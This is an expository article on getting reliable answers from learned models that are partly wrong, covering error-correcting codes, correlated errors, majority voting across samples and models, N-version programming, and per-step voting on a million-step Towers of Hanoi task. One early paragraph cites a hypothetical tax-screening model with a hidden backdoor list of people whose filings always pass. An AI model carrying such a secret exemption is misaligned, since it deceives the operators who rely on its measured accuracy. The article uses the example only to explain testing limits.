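# Recovering correct outputs from a learned model that is partly wrong

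## What it means for a learned model to be partly wrong

A learned model is a computer program whose behaviour comes from data rather than hand-written rules. A training procedure adjusts a large set of numbers, the model's weights, until the program's outputs fit a set of examples. Learned models include the language models behind chat assistants and programs that sort images or flag suspicious tax returns.

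No learned model is right all the time, but many are right most of the time, which makes it possible to recover correct answers from them. Some techniques for doing this are older than machine learning. A user can ask the model several times and take a vote, add redundant symbols to its output, ask related questions and combine the replies, test each answer before accepting it, or ask the model to review its answer. Engineers who run models on unreliable chips have other methods for handling arithmetic errors. A partial error affects only some inputs, some samples, or some parts of a model's output or computation, and which of these it affects determines which techniques help.

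### Where the errors fall

Accuracy is an average over inputs, so a model that is accurate overall can still be consistently wrong on a small set of them. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) describes a hypothetical tax authority that buys a screening model from an outside firm. The model classifies 90% of randomly drawn filings correctly, but the firm has built in a secret list of people whose filings always pass. The 90% figure is true but doesn't help predict what happens to a person on the list. An innocent gap in the training data could produce the same pattern of errors as this deliberate one.

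Language models add a second kind of variation because they normally pick each word, or fragment of a word, at random according to probabilities they compute, so the same question can get a right answer once and a wrong one the next time. The per-input success probability p is the chance that a fresh sample is correct on a given input. In *Bank-World*, Rupawalla (2026) gave four current models eight attempts at each of a set of simulated banking tasks. On the 25 tasks that came as a single message, Google's Gemini 4 Argon fully completed 38.5% of its attempts and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 completed 42%. Opus passed all eight attempts on six tasks, some on eleven and none on eight, while Gemini passed all eight on no task, some on nineteen and none on six. Gemini's failures therefore fell more often on tasks where another attempt might have succeeded.

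If each attempt at an input succeeds independently with probability p, R attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)^R. As R grows, this shrinks to zero for any p above zero and stays at 1 when p is zero. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) defines an error floor as the share of inputs with p = 0, which no number of retries can reduce. *Blind Spots* (2026) reports 32 attempts per task on jobs that a model performs by typing commands into a terminal. On one set of tasks, a small model, Tmax-9B, succeeded 55.1% of the time on a single attempt and solved 84.0% of the tasks at least once in 32 attempts. The other 16% need not be the floor, which is hard to measure because an input with a 2% success probability still has about an even chance of failing 32 times in a row. Recovering a correct answer also requires something to pick out the good attempt. In this experiment,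 that was the benchmark's own verifier, a procedure that accepts or rejects a proposed answer.

Long outputs can be wrong in one place and right everywhere else. *LLM-BabyBench* (Malek, Choukrani and colleagues, 2025) describes a small grid world in text, lists a series of moves, and asks where the moving figure ends up. The model claude-opus-4-6 was right 99% of the time for lists of one to three moves and 77% of the time for 26 moves or more. A weaker model, Llama-4-Scout, fell from 94% to 5%. If each step succeeded with probability 0.99, independently of the others, 26 steps in a row would succeed with probability 0.99^26, or about 77%. But the Claude model was still right 99% of the time for seven to ten moves, where this formula gives 90% to 93%, so its chance of a slip per move is probably not constant.

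Rupawalla's results show the same pattern in office work. The agent made the correct main decision in 574 of the 800 single-message attempts, but left required actions incomplete in 173 of those 574. A method that can locate the faulty part can keep the rest.

The last kind of error comes from the chip, which may multiply wrongly even when the weights are as good as training could make them. In *Fault-tolerant foundation models*, McCourt, Fiete and Chuang (2026) simulate hardware that saves energy by running at voltages too low for perfect arithmetic. Small blocks of multiplications drop out at random, and the blocks differ each time the model runs. *The Probabilistic Fault Tolerance of Neural Networks in the Continuous Limit* (2019) likewise treats random failure as the most realistic case for hardware, in contrast to the worst-case disturbances an adversary would choose.

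### Redundancy and the three-copy code

Nearly all the methods rely on redundancy, which means keeping more data than the answer needs so that a mistake in one place can be detected by comparing it with the rest. The simplest form is the repetition code, which stores several copies of a value and takes the majority. MacKay introduces it in *Information Theory, Inference, and Learning Algorithms* with a disk drive that gets one bit in ten wrong, because a patch of magnetic material may flip by itself or background noise may disrupt the reading circuit.

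Suppose the drive stores each bit three times and each copy is wrong with probability e. The majority is wrong if exactly two copies are wrong, which has probability 3e²(1 − e), or if all three are wrong, which has probability e³. Together that makes

3e² − 2e³

and for e = 0.1 the result is 0.028. The error rate falls from 10% to 2.8%, at three times the storage. More copies do better, but not cheaply. MacKay wants an error rate of 10⁻¹⁵ for a drive that anyone would buy, and gives about sixty copies as the number needed. The formula also cuts the other way. At e = 0.5 the vote gains nothing, and beyond that it does harm: copies that are wrong 60% of the time yield a majority that is wrong about 65% of the time.

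The calculation assumes that the copies err independently and that the vote counter makes no errors. Without independence, multiplying the probabilities would not be justified.

A learned model can violate the independence assumption with no change in its accuracy. Suppose two models are each right 90% of the time. The first has an independent 10% chance of error on every sample, whatever the input, so a majority vote over three samples lowers its error rate to 2.8%. The second is always right on 90% of inputs and always wrong, in the same way, on the other 10%. Its three samples always agree, so voting leaves its error rate at 10%. A test that tries each input once gives both models the same score. Telling them apart requires repeated samples and a measure of correlation, which the next section covers.

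### Codewords, distance and decoding

Voting over copies is the simplest case of a more general scheme. Hamming (1950), in *Error Detecting and Error Correcting Codes*, developed much of it in response to relay failures at Bell Telephone Laboratories. Two computers there had 8,900 relays in total, and two or three failed each day. The machines could detect a failure but not repair it, so computations left running over nights and weekends often stopped.

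A code is a set of strings of equal length, called codewords. The Hamming distance between two strings is the number of positions in which they differ. The codewords of the three-copy code, 000 and 111, are at distance 3. The minimum distance d of a code is the smallest distance between any two of its codewords. A decoder turns redundant, partly wrong data into the most plausible correct value. The natural decoder picks the codeword nearest to the received string.

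Nearest-codeword decoding always recovers the correct codeword when the number of errors is below d/2. Suppose t errors turn the codeword c into the string y, so that y lies at distance t from c. Any other codeword lies at least d from c, so it lies at least d − t from y. If t is less than d/2, then d − t is greater than t, and c is the nearest codeword. A code with d = 3 therefore corrects one error, and a code with d = 5 corrects two. Coding theorists call this limit the decoding radius. If t equals d/2, y can lie halfway between two codewords. With more errors than that, the decoder may return the wrong codeword without indicating an error.

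That argument holds whether the errors are random, systematic or malicious, because it depends only on how many positions are wrong. Whether the errors are independent matters earlier, when someone has to argue that their number will stay small.

Protecting four bits by keeping three copies of each gives a distance of 3 and takes twelve bits. Hamming's code achieves the same distance with only seven, by adding three check digits to the four bits of information. Each check digit makes the number of ones even over its own selection of positions. In Hamming's example, an error in the fifth position changes the codeword 0111100 to 0111000. The first check, over positions 1, 3, 5 and 7, then fails. The second, over 2, 3, 6 and 7, holds, and the third, over 4, 5, 6 and 7, fails. Writing 1 for a failure and 0 for a success, with the third check on the left, gives 101, which is five in binary and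 the position of the error.

An erasure is an error whose location is known, so the value can be treated as missing. Erasures are much easier to repair than errors at unknown locations. If any two codewords differ in at least d positions, they still differ in at least one after d − 1 positions are erased. The three-copy code, for example, can correct two erasures but only one error at an unknown location. Good error detection is therefore useful even without a separate way to correct errors. In the hardware that McCourt and colleagues simulate, a low-overhead check finds a faulty group of multiplications and leaves it out of the sum. An error of any size then becomes a missing term, which is close to an erasure, and the model has to compensate for it.

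### When the corrector can fail too

So far we have assumed that the decoder makes no errors. *Biological error correction codes generate fault-tolerant neural networks* (Zlokapa, Tan and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes error correction, which repairs a value using noiseless parts, from fault tolerance, where all the parts are faulty, including those that do the correcting.

The three-copy example shows the difference. Suppose the device that counts the votes also gives the wrong result 10% of the time. The final answer is then wrong with probability 0.9 × 0.028 + 0.1 × 0.972, or about 12%, which is worse than a single unprotected copy. John von Neumann showed that other arrangements of such parts can do better if the component error rate is below a threshold. Below that threshold, a computation of any length can be made as reliable as its designer wishes.

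With language models, the distinction depends on what does the correcting. An ordinary program that counts identical answers on an ordinary chip is, for practical purposes, a perfect vote counter, but a second language model that judges the first one's answers can make mistakes of its own. *Bank-World* relies on such a judge for part of its grading, and the judge, OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol, was also one of the four models under test. Claude Opus 5.5 graded the same attempts again and agreed on 97.0% of the single-message criteria that called for a model's judgment. This is somewhat reassuring, but as Rupawalla notes, agreement between judges does not establish that a grade is correct, because two judges can make the same mistake.

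### Two things called self-correction

The word "self-correction" has two unrelated meanings in this literature. In theoretical computer science, program self-correction means computing a function correctly on every input by querying a program that is correct on most inputs. The idea goes back to the 1980s, and Blum, Luby and Rubinfeld are among its originators.

Goldwasser and colleagues give the example of a program that adds and subtracts modulo n (keeping only the remainder after division by n) and is wrong on a randomly scattered 15% of inputs. To find x + y, a user can draw a random number u, have the program compute x + u and y − u, and then have it add the two results, which cancels u. With n = 100, x = 27, y = 45 and u = 60, the two intermediate results are 87 and 85, and their sum modulo 100 is 72, the correct answer. Each of the three calls fails about 15% of the time, so at least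 roughly 55% of rounds give the right answer, and the majority answer over many rounds with fresh values of u is almost always right.

If 27 + 45 is one of this program's bad inputs, repeating the question is useless because the program will return the same wrong number each time. Computing the sum from its answers for randomly chosen other inputs makes the error vary from round to round, and voting can deal with that kind of error. This requires a rule, called a random self-reduction, for getting the answer for one input from the answers for the others. Addition has such a rule, but a question about contract law has no obvious one.

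The other meaning, more common in writing about language models, is self-revision, in which the model takes its own answer as input and changes it. The procedure is not based on an algebraic identity. The same weights produce the answer and the revision, and a revision can make a correct answer wrong.

### Random errors and learned errors

One of Rupawalla's tasks asks the agent to divide $40,000 among three partners. Gemini got the division wrong in all eight attempts, and xAI's Grok 4.7 got it wrong in seven of eight. All fifteen wrong answers were identical to the cent, which is consistent with a single oversight, omitting a $275 receivable. A vote over these two models' sixteen attempts would choose the wrong payments, fifteen to one. Checking the total would not catch the error, because one partner is overpaid by exactly as much as the other two together are underpaid. Opus and Sol divided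 the money correctly every time, so a vote over all four models would choose the right payments, seventeen to fifteen. The example shows that shared errors can defeat a vote, though one task from a private benchmark doesn't establish how common such errors are.

The classical results come from work on disk drives and relays, where errors are roughly random and a flipped bit in one copy usually leaves the next copy unaffected. Random hardware faults in a neural network are fairly close to that setting. Learned errors are not, because they come from the model's data and training, and every sample uses the same weights. A memory chip also starts with the correct value and copies it, whereas a model answering a new question has no correct value to copy, and each sample is another attempt to find one. The question is therefore which methods still work on a trained model's errors, and what each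 method requires of those errors.

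## Finding out whether the errors are independent

The first step in recovering correct answers from a model is to find out how its errors are spread across inputs, since average accuracy doesn't show whether a vote will help. For example, two models can both average 80% accuracy on a set of questions when one has a 0.8 probability of answering each question correctly and the other is always right on 80% of the questions and always wrong on the rest.

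Suppose a user puts each question to each model 25 times and takes the majority, counting the vote as lost unless at least 13 answers are right. The even model loses when 12 or fewer of its answers are right, which has probability

Σ C(25, k) × 0.8^k × 0.2^(25 − k), summed over k = 0 to 12, ≈ 0.00037

or about one question in 2,700. The split model still gets 20% of the questions wrong, at 25 times the cost.

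Samples from a language model are separate random draws, so on a fixed question they are mathematically independent, including for the split model. The dependence appears because the user doesn't know what kind of question it is. If the split model gets a question wrong once, it will get it wrong again, whereas a wrong answer from the even model doesn't change the chance that its next answer will be wrong.

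### How a shared cause limits a vote

Aksu (2026), in *Odds Law*, covers all such cases with one argument. Let S stand for everything the voters have in common on a given occasion, such as the question itself, a misleading document they have all read, or a gap in their training data. Let p(S) be the chance that a single vote is right given S. Once S is fixed the votes are independent, so with more and more votes the share of correct ones settles at p(S). The majority ends up right if p(S) is above one half and wrong if it is below. Averaged over occasions, and leaving aside the borderline case where p(S) is exactly one half,

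error of the majority → probability that p(S) < 1/2

For the even model this limit is zero, and for the split model it is 20%.

*Selective Verification in Multi-Agent Orchestration with Large Language Models* (Krishnamaneni and Kurni, 2026) works through an intermediate case. Nine workers vote on a yes-or-no question. If each errs independently 20% of the time, their majority is wrong in 1.96% of cases. If in one case out of ten the workers all rely on the same flawed evidence, and this raises each worker's error rate to 80% in those cases, the majority is wrong 11.57% of the time overall, compared with 26% for a single worker. Adding workers cannot bring the majority's error rate below 10%, because in the flawed cases each vote is more likely to be wrong than right.

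A unanimous vote is weaker evidence of a correct answer than it seems. In this example, the nine workers are wrong in 10% of the cases where they all agree. This rises to 24% if the flawed evidence makes each worker wrong 90% of the time instead of 80%. Nine misled workers then agree on the wrong answer 39% of the time (0.9⁹), while nine workers with sound evidence agree on the right one only 13% of the time (0.8⁹).

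### The effective number of voters

A single number can summarise how much the votes depend on each other. Score each vote 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong, let p be the average success rate, and let r be the correlation between the scores of two voters. The even model has r = 0 and the split model has r = 1. For n voters, the variance of the share of correct votes is

p(1 − p) × (1 + (n − 1)r) / n

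For m independent voters it would be p(1 − p)/m. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of voters:

m = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

As the number of voters n grows, the equivalent number of independent voters m approaches 1/r, where r is the correlation between the voters' errors. In Aksu's example, a committee of a thousand with r = 0.1 counts as about ten independent voters. A hundred voters with the same correlation already count as 9.2, so the other nine hundred add the equivalent of less than one independent voter.

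A thousand such voters can still be more accurate than ten. The effective number describes how tightly the share of correct votes clusters around its average, but the majority is correct whenever that share is above one half. As Aksu points out, if p(S) exceeds one half under every cause, voting still converges on the right answer, only more slowly. The four models below all have an average accuracy of 80%, and the middle two also have the same correlation.

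| Success probability per question | r | Error with 1 vote | Error with 25 votes | Limit with more votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 on every question | 0 | 20% | 0.04% | 0% |
| 0.88 on 5/7 of questions, 0.6 on 2/7 | 0.1 | 20% | 4.4% | 0% |
| 0.84 on 10/11 of questions, 0.4 on 1/11 | 0.1 | 20% | 7.7% | 9.1% |
| 1 on 80% of questions, 0 on 20% | 1 | 20% | 20% | 20% |

The model whose accuracy drops to 0.4 on some questions does worse with unlimited votes than with 25, because on those questions a small vote is sometimes right by luck and a large one almost never is.

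### Running the model twice

The correlation is easy to estimate. Take a set of questions with known answers and run the model on all of them twice, with the same randomness settings that it will have in use. Let e be the share of wrong answers in a run, which should be about the same both times, and c the share of questions wrong in both runs. If the errors are independent, c should be close to e². The correlation is

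r = (c − e²) / (e(1 − e))

With 1,000 questions and 200 errors in each run, independence predicts about 40 questions wrong both times, while the split model predicts 200. A count of 56 corresponds to a correlation of r = 0.1. Chance typically moves the count by about five either way, so 56 is good evidence of dependence. With only 100 questions, the same correlation would produce five or six coinciding errors where independence predicts four, a difference too small to distinguish from chance.

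Two runs are not enough to show how far voting can reduce errors. Both of the middle models in the table would produce about 56 coinciding errors, although voting eventually corrects all the errors of one and leaves the other with a 9.1% error rate. To tell them apart, the user has to rerun each question that went wrong many more times and look for those with a success rate below one half. Only the new runs should count towards this rate, because the user picked the questions for having failed, and including the original failures would make them look harder than they are.

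The next step is to change one shared factor at a time and recount how often the answers are wrong together. Comparing a question with a rephrased version shows how much the errors depend on the wording, and comparing two models shows how much they depend on the weights and training data. It also helps to record whether the wrong answers are the same, since three different wrong answers can't outvote two right ones.

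If repeated runs rarely fail on the same question, sampling again and voting will probably work. Voting across several phrasings or several models can help if they fail separately. When every phrasing and every model gives the same wrong answer, the correction has to come from somewhere else, such as a calculation or a checker, though a checker can miss the same errors as the model.

Checking whether errors are independent requires an answer key. Without one, a user can see that at least one of two runs is wrong when they disagree, but will miss the errors they share, which are the ones that make voting fail.

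### Repeated runs of one model

Qi, Majumdar and Pournaras (2026) ran a test of this kind in *AI Alignment for Digital Democracy*. They gave language models profiles of real respondents to a United States election survey, listing race, gender, age, education, ideology and interest in politics, and asked how each person had voted for president. The survey covered the 2012, 2016 and 2020 elections and had 10,912 respondents in total. Each model predicted each vote five times at temperature 0.7, which leaves a fair amount of randomness in the choice of words.

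Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave the same answer in all five runs for 99.3% to 99.6% of respondents, and the smaller Llama-3.1-8B did so for 84% to 90%. Accuracy was much lower than consistency. For 2020, Claude was right about 84.8% of respondents, but its runs agreed for 99.6%, so at least 97% of its errors must have appeared in all five runs.

The errors were also biased in particular directions. Claude put the Democratic share among men between 8.5 and 10.6 points too low in every election, even when the majority answer from five runs was used. For both models in all three elections, the largest error for racial groups after five runs was statistically indistinguishable from the largest error after one. Llama's runs disagreed much more often than Claude's, but voting didn't help with Llama either.

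Predicting a vote is an unusual task, because a profile doesn't determine how someone votes. Some of the 15% may be people whose choice no predictor could have guessed, and a model that always gives its best guess will be consistently wrong about them. This doesn't explain an error of ten points across all men, but the near-perfect consistency may not carry over to other tasks. In Rupawalla's banking tasks, Gemini 4 Argon usually had both successes and failures on the same task. The correlation between errors depends on both the model and the task, so users have to measure it on their own task.

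### Different models

Asking several models may not correct one model's repeated mistakes, because the others may share them. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) gave fifteen models 305 multiple-choice questions, each with four options, at temperature 0. The most accurate model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, answered 90.5% correctly, while a majority vote of all fifteen answered 84.3% correctly. When models got a question wrong, they picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

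Manrique and colleagues conclude that majority voting doesn't help, because the models fail together. The errors are certainly dependent. If the fifteen models erred independently at their measured rates, they would all be right on about three of the 305 questions, but they were all right on 95. The majority vote would also be wrong on around 2% of questions, but it was wrong on 15.7%.

The vote was more accurate than the average model but less accurate than the best. The fifteen models averaged 74.6% accuracy, and the vote made over a third fewer errors than that average. Only four of the models beat it. Someone who doesn't know which model is best would therefore gain from the vote, though someone who does know would do better to use that model. Some of the shortfall also comes from giving Command R, which was right 57.7% of the time, the same weight as Gemini.

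At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, which Manrique and colleagues take as a sign that the group contains the correct answers. This is weak evidence, because if fifteen people each guessed at random among four options, at least one would be right 98.7% of the time (1 − 0.75¹⁵).

Every model got the same five questions wrong, and not all of these failures are the models' fault. One question depends on a resolution that the prompt didn't include. Manrique and colleagues class another as ambiguous and a third as a matter of contested doctrine. One of the ten hardest questions also has an option that reads "thirty percent (10%)". A faulty question or answer key is also a shared cause of errors and will make good models appear to share a mistake, so it is worth reading the questions that every model fails before drawing conclusions about the models.

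*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) covers far more models, with 349 from a Hugging Face leaderboard and 71 from the HELM leaderboard. For each pair of models, it reports how often the two choose the same answer when both are wrong. Two of Meta's Llama models agreed on 97% of such questions because one was built from the other. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 agreed on 99.87%, though there is no publicly stated link between them. That rate is based on the roughly 22% of test questions that both models got wrong.

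More accurate models also had more strongly correlated errors, so a user can't count on better models to make the errors in a vote more independent. The correlation may be stronger because accurate models err mostly on the hardest questions and the faulty ones, which are the same for all of them.

In *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model*, Turkmen, Buyukates and Bastopcu (2026) study which models to combine. They turned 4,183 medical exam questions into true-or-false statements and ran twelve models on them. From the share of statements that each pair got wrong together, they fitted a statistical model in which each model's errors depend on a hidden variable. This variable combines a difficulty shared by all the models with noise specific to that model, both normally distributed. The correlation ρ between two models' hidden variables averaged 0.55. It was roughly 0.7 to 0.8 for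 models from the same family and 0.4 to 0.5 for models from different ones. On film reviews, which the models classified as positive or negative, the average was 0.90.

ρ is not the same as r, and for the same data it is usually larger. It leads directly to a limit, though. If every model has accuracy α and every pair has the same ρ, then even the best possible way of combining unlimited models leaves an error of

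Φ(Φ⁻¹(1 − α) / √ρ)

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard bell curve. With α = 0.8 and ρ = 0.55 this comes to about 13%. The formula gives a limit above zero for any positive ρ, because a bell curve always has a tail, and some questions in that tail are hard enough to push every model below one half. Whether real questions behave this way is an assumption, although the fitted model did reproduce how often several models failed on the same statement.

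The gain from choosing less correlated models was small. The best group of five had an error of 16.3%, compared with 17.0% when Turkmen and colleagues took the most accurate models. The most accurate single model, GPT-5-chat, had an error of 16.9% in one of the runs. A selection rule that put more weight on variety brought in weak models early and levelled off at an error of about 17.3%, so choosing models for their different errors helps only if they are also fairly accurate.

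### Independently written programs

Software engineers had the same argument forty years ago about N-version programming, in which several teams write a program from the same specification, the versions run side by side, and a voter takes the majority output. The idea came from hardware, where spare parts wear out separately. *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability* explains that design mistakes can't be assumed to occur separately, and that the value of the extra versions depends on how independently they fail.

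*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* describes a test of this assumption that Knight and Leveson ran in 1984 and published in full in 1986. Students at two American universities, each working alone, wrote 27 versions of a program that reads simulated radar data and decides whether to launch an interceptor at an incoming missile. Each version had to pass a different set of 200 test cases, so that testing wouldn't remove the same mistakes from every version. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million random inputs and checked the outputs against those of another version, which had already been through several million test cases.

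Of the 27 programs, 23 were right on more than 99.9% of the inputs, and six of those never failed. But programs failed on the same input more often than they would have if their errors were independent, and on some inputs eight failed at once. A statistical test rejected independence at the 99% confidence level.

On average, a single version failed on 700 inputs per million. If errors were independent, the three-copy formula, 3e² − 2e³, gives 1.5 failures per million for a three-version vote. The measured average was 40. Voting therefore reduced failures by a factor of about 17, while independence would have reduced them by a factor of nearly 500.

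Algirdas Avizienis, a leading advocate of the method, and several of his former students rejected the result. They argued that the student programmers had worked too casually, that the testing was inadequate, and that a disciplined process would have removed most of the faults. In their own experiment at UCLA, they had found only one pair of identical faults among the 82 they removed before the programs were accepted.

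In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson answered that the UCLA group had counted faults in the code when it should have counted failures on the same input. Two programs can contain different mistakes and still fail together. In Knight and Leveson's own experiment, many of the coinciding failures came from faults in seemingly unrelated parts of the programs, but these faults shared the part of the problem that the input exercised. They found no sign that the UCLA study had tested independence. They also pointed to a NASA-led experiment with twenty programs and 921,000 inputs that used a development process close to UCLA's and also rejected independence.

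The reply argues convincingly against independence, but the NASA figures also show that the size of the effect varies. Single versions failed on 6,000 inputs per million, and three-version votes failed on 200. The three-copy formula, which assumes independence, predicts 108, so dependence only about doubled the failures. In the earlier experiment, it multiplied them by more than twenty. Knight and Leveson claimed only that predictions based on independence could be far too optimistic. They never said voting was useless, and rejecting independence doesn't establish that it is.

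The critics also argued that a vote fails only when a majority gives the same wrong output, not when a majority fails in different ways. Knight and Leveson replied that a system producing no result has also failed. That is surely right for an interceptor, but when language models answer a legal question, a split vote can be a useful warning to look the answer up.

Interest in the method has returned now that programs are cheap to write. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) notes that cost was once the main obstacle, and that people have begun using language models to produce many versions from one specification. Versions from a single language model share its weights and training data, so there is more reason to expect them to fail together than there was for the 27 versions written by different students.

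### What a test without errors can certify

Often the test finds no errors. How much this proves follows from a short calculation. If the true error rate is p, the chance of seeing no errors in n independent trials is (1 − p)^n. The highest error rate still compatible with the result, at 95% confidence, is the one for which this chance is 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n

Running 300 trials without an error shows only that the error rate is below about 1%. To claim that a model errs less than once in a million trials, a tester needs about three million trials without an error. Even for the six programs that never failed in Knight and Leveson's tests, the results showed only that each program's failure rate was below about three in a million.

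The trials have to be independent draws from the inputs the model will receive in use. Running 1,000 questions 3,000 times each also makes three million trials, but if the model has a blind spot, all 3,000 runs of a question fall inside it or all outside. For errors of this kind, the test has only 1,000 independent trials and can't rule out a blind spot that covers 0.3% of questions. The rule also applies only to the average error rate, so it doesn't protect the people on the secret list in the tax example if the list is short enough for random filings to miss it.

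Independence is hard to confirm by testing when failures are rare. Suppose two programs each fail once in 10,000 inputs. If they fail independently, they fail together once in 100 million, and confirming that rate takes about 300 million trials with no joint failure. In *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, Butler and Finelli conclude that experiments can't justify assuming independent failures in life-critical systems, and that the arguments offered instead of experiments are too weak to make the assumption an axiom. If two models are each wrong 20% of the time, a thousand questions are enough to expose strong dependence between them. But if both are almost never wrong, a tester may see no joint failures and still have no grounds for multiplying their error rates.

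## Sampling several answers and voting

If a model's wrong answers vary from one sample to the next, the simplest correction is to ask the same question several times and keep the most common answer. For language models, this procedure has been called self-consistency since Wang and colleagues described it in 2023. The user asks the model to reason step by step, samples several chains of reasoning with some randomness, and counts only the final answers. Correct chains reach the same answer even by different routes, while incorrect chains tend to reach different answers. In *The Six Sigma Agent*, Patel, Surendira and colleagues (2026) report accuracy gains of 17.9 percentage points on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and 11.0 and 12.2 points on two similar sets.

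The correct answer can win the vote without a majority if the wrong samples are split among several answers. For example, if each sample has a 40% chance of being correct and a 15% chance of giving each of four wrong answers, the correct answer will almost certainly get the most votes with enough samples, even though most samples are wrong. But if one wrong answer has a 45% chance, taking more samples makes that answer more likely to win. Voting therefore works when the correct answer is more likely than any single wrong answer. For a yes-or-no question, this means the correct answer must have a chance above one half, which is the condition from the previous section.

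### How errors build up over a long task

In many tasks, each step starts from the result of the previous one. The calculation for the grid-world moves applies to any such task. If each step succeeds independently with probability p and nothing repairs a mistake, all s steps succeed with probability p^s. For p = 0.99, that is 37% for 100 steps and 0.004% for 1,000.

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turn the formula round to find the length of task that a model completes half the time:

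s = ln(0.5) / ln(p) ≈ 0.69 / (1 − p)

This gives 69 steps for p = 0.99 and 693 for p = 0.999. Raising p from 99% to 99.9% makes the feasible task ten times as long, though it adds only 0.9 percentage points to the score on a test of single questions.

The formula assumes that p stays constant, but Sinha and colleagues found that it often doesn't. They gave models a dictionary that assigned numbers between −99 and 99 to common five-letter words. On each turn, the model received one word and had to look up its number and add it to a running total. All but the smallest models were almost perfect on the first turn. But even the best, Qwen3-32B, got through 15 turns without a mistake less than half the time. A constant accuracy of 99% per turn would have given 86%.

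To find out why, they edited the model's context (its record of earlier turns) so that a chosen share of its past answers was wrong. Even with a fully correct record, accuracy was somewhat lower at turn 100 than at the start, so length alone reduces accuracy to some extent. The more errors they inserted, the further accuracy fell. This also happened with larger models, but not with models that write out their reasoning before answering. The best of these in 2025, GPT-5, could carry out more than 2,100 steps in a single reply.

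Sinha and colleagues also found that combining parallel outputs from a model did not match the benefit of using a larger one. A vote on the outcome of a long chain comes too late to keep early mistakes out of the context. Splitting the task so that each call to the model receives only the current state keeps those mistakes out and allows a vote after every step.

### First to be ahead by k votes

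In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) vote on each step with a rule they call first-to-ahead-by-k. They keep sampling answers until one has k more votes than any other, then accept it. Sampling stops after k answers if they all agree, so only contested steps get more.

The chance that the right answer wins follows from a symmetry. Take the worst case, where all wrong samples agree with each other, so that each vote is right with probability p and goes to the single rival with probability 1 − p. Any sequence of votes that ends with the right answer k ahead contains some number w of wrong votes and w + k right ones, so its probability is p^(w+k) × (1 − p)^w. Swapping right and wrong votes throughout gives a sequence that ends with the wrong answer k ahead, with probability p^w × (1 − p)^(w+k). The first sequence is (p/(1 − p))^k times as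 likely as the second, whatever w is. The total chances of a right and a wrong result therefore have the same ratio, and since they add up to 1,

probability that a step is right = 1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k)

Each vote raises the right answer's lead by one with probability p and lowers it by one with probability 1 − p, so the lead grows by 2p − 1 per vote on average. Reaching a lead of k therefore takes about k/(2p − 1) model calls.

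If a task has a million steps and p = 0.99, the chance of finishing without an error is about 1 in 10^4365 without voting. Voting with k = 3 reduces the error rate to about 1.03 per million steps, and the whole task succeeds 36% of the time. Raising k to 4 reduces the error rate to about one in 96 million steps and increases the task's success rate to 99%, while the average number of calls per step rises only from 3.06 to 4.08.

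Raising k by one divides the error per step by about p/(1 − p), which is 99 in this example, so the same reliability becomes possible on a task 99 times as long. The required k therefore grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, and the total number of calls with s × log s. The accuracy of a single call matters more. For a 90% chance of completing a million steps, the formulas give:

| Success probability per call | k needed | Calls per step |
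|---|---|---|
| 0.999 | 3 | 3 |
| 0.99 | 4 | 4 |
| 0.9 | 8 | 10 |
| 0.6 | 40 | 200 |
| 0.51 | 402 | 20,100 |

In principle, voting can work whenever the probability p that a single answer is correct is above one half, but a model with p barely above one half needs thousands of times as many calls as a good one.

### Why the vote has to come after every step

A user could instead have the model write m steps per call and vote on the whole block. The chance that a block is entirely right is p^m, and a wrong block can go wrong in so many places that two wrong blocks rarely match. Meyerson and colleagues assume that the strongest rival is a block with one particular mistake, which has probability (1 − p) × p^(m−1). The right block is still p/(1 − p) times as likely as this rival, so the margin k hardly changes. The trouble is that most samples match neither block and count for nothing. The cost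 per step rises by a factor of

1 / p^(m−1)

With p = 0.99, voting on blocks of 100 steps takes 2.7 times as much computation as voting on single steps, blocks of 1,000 take about 23,000 times as much, and voting on complete million-step solutions would never finish. Real models would probably do worse, because the calculation leaves out how a growing context harms later steps.

Voting on individual steps also catches a mistake before the next step can build on it, but someone has to know what the steps are and what information each one needs.

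### A million moves of Towers of Hanoi

Meyerson and colleagues tested the method, which they called MAKER, on a puzzle with three pegs and a stack of disks of different sizes. The player has to move the stack to another peg, one disk at a time, without ever placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With D disks this takes at least 2^D − 1 moves, or 1,048,575 for 20 disks. In earlier experiments, a model that wrote out the full list of moves did well with up to five or six disks, then failed almost completely with more.

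In MAKER, each call gives the model the rules, a strategy, the previous move and the current position of the disks. The strategy is to move the smallest disk one peg clockwise if the previous move was of a different disk, and otherwise to make the only legal move that doesn't involve the smallest disk. The model replies with one move and the resulting position. An ordinary program counts identical replies and passes the position from the winning reply to the next call.

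Before the full run, Meyerson and colleagues measured the error rate of several models on a random sample of steps. OpenAI's gpt-4.1-mini, a small model without extended reasoning, had the lowest projected cost of the proprietary models. They aimed for a 95% chance of complete success. The formula gave k = 3, which meets this target if fewer than about 0.36% of replies are wrong. They also ran the model twice on 10,000 steps and found no step that it got wrong both times.

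This is the two-run test from the previous section, and the result was encouraging but not conclusive. No step in 10,000 failed twice, so by the 3/n rule the rate of double failures is below about 3 in 10,000. A puzzle of a million steps could still have up to about 300 of them.

The full run used more than three million replies and made no errors. The number of undecided steps fell exponentially after the third round of votes, as the theory predicts, so nearly all the replies came from the first three rounds. A simpler rule, accepting the first answer to reach three votes, would also have got every step right.

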